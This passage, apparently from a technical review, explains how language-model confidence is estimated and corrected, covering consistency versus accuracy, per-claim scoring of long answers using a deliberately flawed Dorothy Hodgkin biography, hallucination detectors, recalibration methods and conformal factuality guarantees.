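The improvement had two sources. In arithmetic, the held-out category was easy multiplication, which closely resembled the harder multiplication and easy addition in the training set. There, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On the held-out medical subjects, the correlation was higher for consistency (0.94) than for accuracy (0.81). Tests across datasets showed the same pattern for the ten models on average.

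| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects or medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

The same shift appeared at the level of individual questions. The further a test question was in meaning from the nearest training questions, the more the prediction resembled consistency instead of accuracy. The models learned to predict consistency early, and this ability carried over to every dataset. They learned to predict accuracy later, and for academic subjects and medicine that ability didn't extend beyond the questions they had trained on.

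Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model can read it from its own state for any question. Tracking accuracy is more like the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model succeed at some topics and fail at others. That knowledge is useful only where the observer has seen enough results.

### Confident errors

Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when a model is usually right, but not when it is confidently wrong. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained predictor greatly overestimated the model's accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although the true accuracy was often close to zero.

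A falsehood absorbed from the training text may produce the same internal signal as a fact, and neither a penalty threshold nor a Brier reward removes this difficulty. Both give the model a reason to use whatever evidence of error it has, but that evidence may be missing here. Labelled examples can reveal such errors near the topics they cover. A confidence score trained on questions about UK benefits may reflect which benefit rules the model gets wrong, but on tax questions it may show only how settled the model's answers are. This could help explain why calibration in Damani and colleagues' experiments was so much better on familiar tasks, though nobody has tested this in their models.

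It is uncertain how far the result extends to larger models, because Yax and colleagues used small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among samples for two models from different families on 100 trivia questions. Every extra sample agreed with four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Stated confidence may therefore contain information that agreement misses, but the evidence is limited because the models made only 17 errors in total and the study used only three extra samples per question to measure agreement.

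## Scoring individual claims in a long answer

A score for each claim in an answer is the closest equivalent language models have to pLDDT, AlphaFold's per-residue confidence score. A program splits the answer into claims, scores each one, and then flags, softens or deletes those with low scores.

Suppose a chatbot writes this biography:

> Dorothy Hodgkin was a British chemist, born in Cairo in 1910. She took her doctorate at Cambridge and worked out the structure of penicillin. In 1962 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which she shared with Max Perutz.

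The first two sentences are correct. But Hodgkin won her Nobel Prize alone, in 1964. Perutz shared the 1962 prize with John Kendrew.

### Splitting the answer

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prompted their model to write one fact per line and to replace pronouns with names, so that each line would make sense by itself. Hodgkin's biography yields nine claims, seven of them true. Its last sentence combines one true claim (she won the prize) with two false ones, so no single score for that sentence could be right for all three.

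Splitting an answer into claims is fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand and found only one that misstated the original answer. Another 13 made sense only in context, and the model had missed three claims.

### Support from other answers

One way to score the claims is to ask the chatbot for the biography several more times and see which claims come up again. Semantic entropy uses the same idea for short answers, but two long biographies almost never have exactly the same meaning, so they have to be compared claim by claim. For each claim, a small language model estimates the probability that each new biography implies it. The claim's score is the average of these probabilities.

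With five new biographies, the results might look like this:

| Claim | True? | Biographies that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin was British | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Hodgkin was a chemist | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Hodgkin was born in Cairo | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Hodgkin was born in 1910 | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Hodgkin took her doctorate at Cambridge | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Hodgkin worked out the structure of penicillin | Yes | 5 of 5 |
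| Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Hodgkin won the prize in 1962 | No | 1 of 5 |
| Hodgkin shared the prize with Max Perutz | No | 1 of 5 |

Two of the new biographies don't mention the doctorate. A scorer that checked only for contradictions would give that claim 100%, while one that checks for support gives it 60%. Bouchard and colleagues found that checking for support worked better in all ten of their combinations of model and question set. A likely reason is that an invented detail seldom turns up twice. But a true fact that is rarely mentioned also gets a low score.

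Some more elaborate scorers build a network that links each claim to all the answers that support it, and give higher scores to claims near the centre. Others turn each claim into a question, ask the model that question several times, and check whether the replies agree. This second method often fails for very small claims. For example, "What was Hodgkin's profession?" has at least two good answers, chemist and crystallographer, so the replies could disagree without either being wrong.

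### Token probabilities and direct questions

A developer with access to token probabilities can score a claim without generating more answers, by combining the probabilities of the tokens that express it. Suppose the model writes "in 1962" as three tokens, "in", "19" and "62", with probabilities of 95%, 98% and 45%. Their product, 42%, reflects the low probability of "62". The average, 79%, partly hides it, and the highest value, 98%, hides it completely.

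A refinement called claim-conditioned probability is also based on the tokens the model might have written instead. It uses a language model to separate alternatives that fit the claim from those that contradict it. Nearly writing "scientist" instead of "chemist" need not count against the claim, but nearly writing "64" instead of "62" should.

The simplest way to score a claim is to ask the model how likely the claim is to be true. Bouchard and colleagues had the model choose one of six phrases, from "no chance" (0%) to "almost certain" (100%).

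### Flagging words as the model writes them

The scorers above need at least a finished claim, and usually a finished answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents one that works while the model is still writing. It looks for invented names, dates, citations and similar items, which have a clear start and end in the text.

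The detector is a classifier that multiplies the model's activations at each token by learned weights, adds the results, and converts the total to a probability that the token belongs to an invented item. This adds almost no computation. An item's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because often only one token is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the mistake may be only in the final "02".

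To get labels, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark the items in thousands of long answers as supported or unsupported. They trained the detector on about 25,000 labelled answers, including short answers to trivia questions. They also tested a version that makes small trainable changes to the language model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The detectors' training data included no medical questions of this kind.

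| Detector | General factual questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Classifier alone | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Classifier with changes to the model | 0.90 | 0.91 |

These results are much better than the 0.687 that Farquhar and colleagues got from a classifier trained on 400 short questions. The type of training data matters as well as the amount, since detectors trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones, however many examples they had. A follow-up, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), reports further improvement from replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network.

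The best detector caught only about 70% of the invented items when its cut-off was set to allow false alarms on 10% of the sound ones. In an answer with 40 sound items and 10 invented ones, it would catch seven errors, miss three and raise four false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for high-stakes use.

The detector is also less suited to errors that link real things wrongly. In Hodgkin's biography, it should catch the wrong date "1962". "Max Perutz" is harder to catch because Perutz was a real chemist who won the prize that year, and the mistake is in connecting him with Hodgkin.

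### Showing, softening or deleting

Suppose a program leaves claims with at least 80% support unchanged, softens those between 40 and 80%, and deletes the rest. A language model then rewrites the biography:

> Dorothy Hodgkin was a British chemist, born in Cairo in 1910. She worked out the structure of penicillin and may have taken her doctorate at Cambridge. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

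Both errors are gone, but the program also cast doubt on a true claim, and the reader no longer learns when Hodgkin won the prize. Highlighting "1962" would have shown the reader what to look up. Bouchard and colleagues warn that deleting claims can lead readers to trust an answer too much, because the new text looks more certain and may still contain errors. Their software therefore keeps the original answer and every claim's score alongside the edited version.

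Deleting low-scoring claims makes answers more accurate, but it also removes many true claims. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 original claims, 72 were true. About 45 of the 50 that remained were true, so roughly 27 of the 50 deleted claims were also true.

Obeso and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they made Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score rose too high. On a set of short factual questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

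The right cut-off depends on how bad it is to keep a false claim or lose a true one. With labelled examples, a developer can choose a cut-off that carries a statistical guarantee. A test by Bouchard and colleagues provides little evidence that a cut-off chosen on one subject works on another. They suggest that it does, because moving cut-offs between biographies and science questions barely changed the F1 score, their measure of success. But on the science questions, the scores of about 0.84 were no better than those from accepting every claim.

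### How well the scorers work

Bouchard and colleagues compared the scorers on 500 biographies and on 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the range of AUROCs across these models for the best version of each scorer.

| Scorer | Biographies | Science and geography |
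|---|---|---|
| Support from whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Asking the model | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Turning claims into questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best scorer for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Simple support matched the network method to within about 0.01 and takes much less computation. For an answer with 25 claims, it needs one call to split the answer into claims and ten more answers, though five gave nearly the same results. A method that turns each claim into one question and collects six replies to each question takes about 176 calls.

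The scores are less useful as probabilities. The ECE for simple support was 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on the other questions. A stricter test compares its Brier score with that of a constant forecast equal to the model's overall accuracy. Simple support beat the constant forecast on biographies for four of the five models, but did not clearly beat it on science and geography for any of them. A developer could use these scores to decide which claims to check first, but should recalibrate them before printing "80% likely" beside a claim.

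Agreement between answers gives better probabilities when the question has one final answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four confidence scores on seven sets of science and mathematics questions, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models. Only one score, the share of ten responses that reached the same conclusion, was well calibrated. The models' stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and the probability they assigned to "true" was often close to 100% whether or not the answer was right.

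Claim-conditioned probability failed in the opposite direction because Müller and colleagues multiplied the scores of all the tokens in a response. Responses to the hardest question set averaged 2,403 tokens, so even if each token had a score of 99.9%, the product would be only 9%. For a single claim of ten tokens, it would be about 99%.

The benchmark scored only the final conclusions. A response can reach the right number through a faulty step, and agreement on the number would not show which step was wrong.

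### A test with exact answers

Checking claims against articles or search results introduces its own errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoided this by using tasks for which a computer can produce the one correct output. The models had to multiply matrices, predict what a program would return, write out the complement of a DNA strand, or list every animal in a passage in order. The main test covered 55 models and six tasks with nearly 55,000 elements, such as single numbers in a matrix.

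Amit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AUROC. The first pools elements from many answers, so a score can do well if it is high for everything in easy answers and low for everything in hard ones. The second compares only elements within the same answer, which is what a reader needs to find the errors in a paragraph. On the second measure, many models scored only 0.45 to 0.7, where 0.5 is chance.

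Bouchard and colleagues calculate each AUROC over all of a model's claims on a question set, so part of their 0.79 may come from distinguishing biographies of well-known people from those of obscure ones. Amit and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence but not support from other answers, so it is uncertain how much worse that method would do if claims were compared only within single answers.

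In this test, scores ranked better for larger units, such as a matrix row rather than a single number. Bouchard and colleagues found the reverse, that claims were easier to score than sentences. The two results involve different scorers and very different material, and a biography is closer than a matrix to what most chatbot users read.

Token probabilities gave better results than stated confidence. The best way to combine them for ranking was to add their logarithms. This puts elements in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, which is how "in 1962" got its score of 42%.

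Models trained to reason were much more accurate than comparable models without that training, but their scores were worse at separating right elements from wrong ones. Amit and colleagues' estimates of this loss in AUROC range from about 5% in one analysis to 23% in another.

### Training a model to score its own claims

A model could also learn to attach a confidence to each claim before it writes the answer. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained models to do this with a method called CURE. The model first reasons about the relevant facts and notes any uncertainty. It then lists separate claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. A program drops the claims whose confidence is below a chosen cut-off, and the model writes the final answer from the rest, with the confidence shown beside each claim.

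Training has three stages:

1. **Learning the format.** The model imitates examples whose confidence values a larger model has corrected after a fact-check: above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for unclear ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. **Learning the confidence.** The model sees pairs of responses that make the same claims with different confidence values, and learns to prefer the corrected version.
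3. **Learning to make true claims.** Each true claim earns 0.4 points and each false one loses 0.6. Adding a claim therefore pays only if its chance of being true is above 60%. This reward affects only the words of the claims, so that it doesn't disturb the confidence values.

Liu and Wang also tried to train confidence and accuracy together, by adding a Brier-score term to the reward for true claims. About 95% of the confidence values then rose above 0.9. One reason is that the model was making mostly true claims by that point, so high confidence was usually rewarded. Another is that the reward covered a whole response. Two responses to the same question usually make different claims, and those differences masked the effect of better confidence values.

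The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy figures compare CURE with L2RF, an earlier method that rewards accurate, detailed and relevant answers. The AUROCs compare CURE's confidence values with the original model's token probabilities.

| Test | Accuracy, L2RF | Accuracy, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
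| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

The 39.9% gain on biographies is relative and amounts to 19 percentage points. This is still a large improvement, but a model can also raise its accuracy by choosing easier claims. Liu and Wang checked for this with a test that lists the facts a good answer should include, and they report that CURE covered a competitive share of them.

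The confidence values improved less than the accuracy. On biographies, they ranked claims slightly worse than the original model's token probabilities did, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.124 to 0.189. On FactBench, CURE's Brier score was 0.195, whereas giving every claim a confidence of 84.4% would have scored a better 0.132. Training claim by claim has so far made answers more accurate, but the confidence values need recalibration before readers can take them literally.

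### What claim scores leave out

Splitting can change what a statement means. If the biography had said "Some websites say that Hodgkin shared the prize", a splitter might drop the first four words and turn a true statement into a false one. Telling the splitter to make every claim self-contained reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

A true claim can also mislead. Hodgkin took her doctorate at Cambridge, but she took her first degree at Oxford and spent nearly all her career there. If the biography leaves out Oxford, a reader could easily take her for a Cambridge scientist. The claim about her doctorate would pass a fact-check, and scoring each claim wouldn't reveal the omission. Researchers can test for omissions with a list of expected facts, as Liu and Wang did, but someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar person has no such list.

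Whether a claim counts as true depends on the source used to check it. Bouchard and colleagues had a language model compare claims with Wikipedia articles and reject anything an article didn't support, so a true detail missing from the article counted as an error. Obeso and colleagues likewise treated items with insufficient evidence as invented. When they planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

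Amit and colleagues show that random labelling errors pull a scorer's measured AUROC towards 0.5. If 10% of the labels are wrong in a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, a scorer with a real AUROC of 0.86 appears to have one of 0.79. Errors that aren't random can instead make a scorer look better than it is, for example if the model that checks the claims makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote them.

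### Twenty claims at 95%

If an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For that chance to reach 95%, each claim would need to be about 99.7% likely to be true.

Answers in every row of this table average one false claim, but dependence between the errors still changes the result, as it does with ten claims.

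| Pattern of errors | Chance that all 20 claims are true |
|---|---|
| Independent | 36% |
| Four groups of five, each group all true or all false | 81% |
| All 20 true or all 20 false | 95% |
| Exactly one error in every answer | 0% |

Errors in real answers seem to cluster in the same sentences. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were true, and a sentence contained about five claims. If errors were independent, only about 20% of sentences would have been entirely right, but Bouchard and colleagues' grader accepted 46%. The comparison is rough because they excluded subjective claims from the 72% figure but not from the 46%.

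Amit and colleagues found evidence that one error can cause another. In the DNA task, each correct letter depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake gives a model no logical reason to make a later one. They altered earlier letters in the models' answers and had the models write the next letter again. Introducing errors lowered the chance of a correct letter by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting errors raised it by 12. Across all six tasks, once 15% of the earlier elements were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time.

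In Hodgkin's biography, the wrong year may have led to the wrong name. Once the model had written "1962", Perutz was a likely name to follow, because he won the chemistry prize that year. A program that scores each claim separately could delete the year and leave Perutz in place, so after removing or correcting a claim, it should rescore the claims that came after it.

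## What recalibration and coverage guarantees can supply

Many confidence scores, such as agreement between sampled biographies, rank outputs better than they estimate probabilities. A developer who has some labelled outputs can use them to correct the scores, or to choose a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee, without retraining the model.

### Correcting the numbers

Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, T. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) called it the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective. The method divides logits, the raw values that a network converts into probabilities, by T. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or a logit of 2.94. If T is 2, the logit falls to 1.47, which converts back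 to 81%. Similarly, 80% becomes 67% and 60% becomes 55%. To choose T, the developer tries different values on labelled answers and keeps the one with the best Brier or logarithmic score.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, T, so a few labels are enough to estimate it. But dividing the logit by T leaves a confidence of 50% unchanged, even if only 30% of those answers are right. Platt scaling, an older method, can correct this because it also adds a constant to the logit.

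Isotonic regression, a way of choosing the bins of a reliability diagram, can also recalibrate scores, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. The usual procedure, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calls the pool adjacent violators algorithm, is easy to do by hand. Suppose a developer sorts ten labelled answers from the lowest score to the highest and writes 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

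0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1

Working from left to right, the developer merges neighbours whenever the share of right answers falls. The third answer is right and the next two are wrong, so those three merge into a group that is 33% right. The sixth, seventh and eighth merge into a group that is 67% right. The recalibrated scores are

0%, 0%, 33%, 33%, 33%, 67%, 67%, 67%, 100%, 100%

Isotonic regression has not reversed the order of any two answers, but it has reduced ten different scores to four, so some answers are now tied. The top score of 100% is based on only two examples. Estimates from so few examples are unreliable, so isotonic regression needs more labels than temperature scaling.

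Recalibration can change which score looks best. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) scored the claims in biographies that Llama 2 7B wrote of 8,541 people, then recalibrated the scores with labelled claims.

| Claim score | Brier score before | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Support from other biographies | 0.475 | 0.152 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.274 | 0.157 |
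| Stated confidence | 0.177 | 0.161 |

After recalibration, support from other biographies went from the worst Brier score to the best, and the same happened with a second model, Mistral 7B. A developer who compared only the original Brier scores would have discarded the most informative confidence score.

### Turning ipTM into a probability

Biologists often select predicted protein complexes whose ipTM, AlphaFold's score for how well it has placed the chains, is above a cut-off. The score is not itself a probability, so an ipTM of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the interface is right. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) tested whether ipTM could be read this way and used isotonic regression to convert it into a probability.

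Sagadinov and colleagues measured quality with DockQ, a 0-to-1 scale of interface accuracy on which 0.23 counts as acceptable, 0.49 as medium and 0.80 as high quality. Fewer predictions pass the stricter thresholds, so a single ipTM value cannot be the probability of passing each one. They therefore fitted a separate mapping for each threshold, using 269,105 AlphaFold 3 predictions for 7,045 antibody complexes, and tested the mappings on 62,681 predictions for 1,257 newer complexes.

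| DockQ threshold | ECE, raw → recalibrated | Brier score, raw → recalibrated | AUROC, raw → recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.146 → 0.028 | 0.121 → 0.093 | 0.927 → 0.926 |
| 0.49 | 0.191 → 0.014 | 0.133 → 0.082 | 0.938 → 0.938 |
| 0.80 | 0.334 → 0.013 | 0.203 → 0.072 | 0.932 → 0.933 |

Recalibration nearly eliminated the calibration error at the strictest threshold, but the AUROC stayed at 0.93. This is expected, because a mapping that never reverses the order of two scores can correct their values but adds no information about which outputs are right. A laboratory that can test only 50 predictions would pick essentially the same 50 before and after recalibration. But after recalibration, it can add up their probabilities to estimate how many will pass, and decide whether the experiment is worth its cost.

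Better ranking requires a better score. pDockQ2, which combines AlphaFold's local confidence at the interface with its predicted aligned error, had a slightly higher AUROC than ipTM at all three thresholds. After Sagadinov and colleagues refitted it to the antibody data, its Brier score at the middle threshold was 0.0814, marginally better than recalibrated ipTM's 0.0821, although its ECE was five times as large. Its better ranking made up for the larger calibration error. Recalibrating pDockQ2 for each threshold might reduce that error while keeping the better ranking, but the study doesn't report that test.

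### When the cases change

A mapping from scores to probabilities that is fitted on one set of cases can fail on another, even if the score ranks both equally well. Suppose that in both sets, 80% of good predictions and 10% of bad ones score above 0.8. If half of the predictions in the first set are good, one scoring above 0.8 has an 89% chance of being good. If only a tenth are good in the second set, the chance falls to 47%, so a mapping fitted on the first set would overstate the probability.

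Sagadinov and colleagues tested this kind of distribution shift with a mapping fitted on 1,922 protein complexes of many types. They applied it unchanged to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database that had experimental structures.

| DockQ threshold | ECE, raw ipTM | ECE, transferred mapping | ECE improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.102 | 0.116 | No |
| 0.49 | 0.092 | 0.163 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.309 | 0.081 | Yes |

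At the middle threshold, the transferred mapping was clearly worse than no recalibration. It helped at the strictest threshold, where raw ipTM was so far off that even a badly fitting correction improved it. The AUROCs changed by less than 0.01, so a user who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

A new mapping needs few local labels. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted mappings on 5 to 90 of the 304 complexes and tested each on the rest. About 30 labels were enough to improve on raw ipTM's ECE at the two lower thresholds, and five were enough at the strictest. The Brier score improved more slowly. For antibodies, a mapping fitted on 50 labelled predictions beat the raw score at every threshold, and the benefit levelled off at 500 to 1,000 labels. The antibody label counts are harder to interpret because predictions for the same complex tend to be right or wrong together.

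All 304 complexes were known to exist. The dataset also contained pairs of proteins that don't interact, but the study left them out because they have no true interface to compare with. The recalibrated number is therefore the chance that a predicted interface is accurate if the proteins form that complex, not the chance that they bind.

### How split conformal prediction works

Recalibration produces a probability, and the user decides what to do with it. In conformal prediction, the user first chooses an acceptable error rate. The method then produces a set of possible values instead of a single one, and the set is made large enough to guarantee that it contains the truth at least a chosen share of the time, which statisticians call the coverage.

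Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor predicting how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The most common version, split conformal prediction, might work like this for 90% coverage:

1. Train any model on some of the patients, and set aside 19 others for calibration.
2. Predict the result for each of the 19 and record the size of the error.
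3. Sort the errors and take the one in position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. Suppose it is 6 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg. If the model predicts a fall of 12, the doctor says "between 6 and 18".

With n calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the conformal quantile is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the 19 calibration patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, then the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are sorted. The interval contains the true value whenever the new error is among the smallest 18, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%.

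The argument doesn't require a good model or a particular distribution of errors, though a poor model gets wider intervals. If there are no ties, coverage with n calibration cases is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For a 90% target, that is between 90 and 95% with 19 cases, and between 90 and 90.1% with 999. For a 95% target with fewer than 19 cases, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so only an infinitely wide interval guarantees that coverage.

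Patients drawn at random from the same population are exchangeable, but patients at a different hospital, or at the same hospital after a change in treatment, may not be exchangeable with them.

### Deleting claims until the rest are probably right

It isn't obvious what a set of possible values would be for a paragraph. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, noticed that a vaguer statement already works like a larger set. "Dorothy Hodgkin won a Nobel Prize in 1962" is true only if she won that year, while "Dorothy Hodgkin won a Nobel Prize" is compatible with any year. An empty answer is compatible with everything. Deleting claims therefore plays the same role as widening an interval, and labelled examples can show how much to delete:

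1. Collect answers to some typical questions, split them into claims, score each claim, and label it true or false.
2. In each answer, find the highest score that any false claim received. A cut-off at that score would remove every error in the answer.
3. Sort these values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above it.

Suppose a developer has 49 labelled biographies and wants 80% of filtered biographies to contain no errors. The cut-off is the value in position 40 (50 × 0.8). If that value is 60%, the program deletes every claim with 60% support or less. In the Hodgkin biography scored earlier, it would delete the false date and the false co-winner, which each had 20% support, but also the true claim about her doctorate, which had exactly 60%.

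The guarantee holds for any claim scorer, even one that assigns scores at random, but a random scorer would meet the target by deleting nearly everything. The scorer determines how many true claims are deleted along with the false ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from paid crowd workers. They scored each claim by how many of five other answers contained it. Fewer than a third of the original biographies were free of errors. Filtering out low-scoring claims raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

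The target applies on average over many possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into halves for calibration and testing, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. Part of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers.

Deleting claims can also break an argument. If a program removes the third step of a mathematical solution, the fourth may no longer follow. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the claims it keeps must also be coherent.

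### How much text survives

Later studies found that strict targets remove most of the answer. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions. With a 90% target, it kept 24% of claims on average. A learned combination of four claim scores raised this to 39%, so the share kept depends heavily on how claims are scored.

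In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, which could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. They scored each claim by its similarity to the passages the model found. The table shows the results for real Google queries.

| Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 100% | 65% |
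| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

A blank answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. At the 95% target, about 98% of all responses succeeded, but 83% of all responses were blank. Of the non-blank responses, 89% were fully supported, which is below the target. The guarantee still holds because it covers blank and non-blank responses together, but a company that advertised "95% of our answers contain no errors" would mislead most readers.

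The method did better on trivia questions, where 51% of answers kept some text at the 95% target and 96% of those were fully supported. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 answers at a time, so with a 95% target the cut-off is the highest of the 30 values. One false claim with a high score can therefore determine how much text every other answer loses. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the same researchers tested two older models with a fixed search procedure. At the 95% target, between 10% and 51% of answers kept some text.

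Cherian and colleagues propose lowering the target probability that an answer is free of errors when a high target would remove too much of the answer. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a short paragraph on how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed almost all of it, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. Their method chooses a level for each question that should keep at least 70% of the claims, then reports that level to the user. Across the medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50 to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were free of errors. The reader gets a usable answer with an honest estimate of its reliability, but that estimate may be low, as with the 63% for the vaccine answer.

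The guarantee also depends on calibration answers that resemble the answers the filter is used on. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers fell below the target with several scorers, especially at high targets and on mathematics problems. When they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, the share fell sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data restored it, but the filter then left many more answers blank. They also point out that filtering can only remove claims, so it cannot supply a correct answer that the model left out.

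### A good average can hide a bad group

A method can meet a 90% coverage guarantee while failing more than half the time for one group. If it has 95% coverage for nine tenths of cases and 45% for the remaining tenth, its average coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

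Liu and Wu found such gaps in the biographies. They defined 77 overlapping groups using facts such as the person's sex, alone or in pairs. After Platt scaling, claim scores based on support typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 1.5 percentage points overall, but by about 24 points in the worst group. Claim deletion met its coverage targets almost exactly on average, but missed them by up to 10 points in a typical group.

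Such failures are likely when the subject is obscure. Cherian and colleagues grouped biographies by how many people had viewed each subject's Wikipedia page in one month. Under the standard method, which used one cut-off for all biographies, the error rate varied with the subject's popularity. They then let the cut-off depend on popularity, which brought the error rate close to the target in every group. The filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about little-known ones.

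### Why no method can guarantee every case

Ideally, a method's intervals would have 90% coverage for each individual case, given everything known about it. Barber and colleagues restate a proof, from work published in 2012 and 2014, that a method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data only if its intervals are infinitely wide on average for almost every case.

A new patient with a precise age, weight and medical history probably matches no earlier patient exactly. To learn from similar patients, the doctor has to assume that they respond similarly. Without that assumption, the response could jump at this exact combination, and no amount of past data could rule that out. An interval that is safe against every such jump has to include every possible value. This limit doesn't apply to features with only a few values, such as blood group, because a doctor can collect many patients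 with each value and calibrate on them separately.

A weaker aim is to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the patients, without saying in advance which groups matter. A method can do this by covering 99.5% of all patients, because even if every miss falls in one group of that size, it misses only 5% of the group. But the intervals may then be far too wide to be useful, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. For claim deletion, a 99.5% target would need at least 199 labelled answers, and the results at 95% suggest that very little text would survive.

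### Groups named in advance

Guarantees become practical again if someone lists the groups that matter beforehand. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) introduced one such approach, multicalibration. A multicalibrated score is calibrated within every listed group, even when groups overlap, as medical questions and questions about children do. The paper proved that multicalibration is achievable for any collection of sufficiently large groups.

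*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) explains why language models need it. A score that is calibrated on average could be consistently too high for academic citations and too low for state capitals. A typical algorithm corrects such errors one at a time:

1. Divide the labelled answers by group and by confidence score, for example "citations scored at 80%".
2. Find the combination with the largest gap between score and observed frequency, giving more weight to combinations with many answers.
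3. Replace the score of those answers with the observed frequency.
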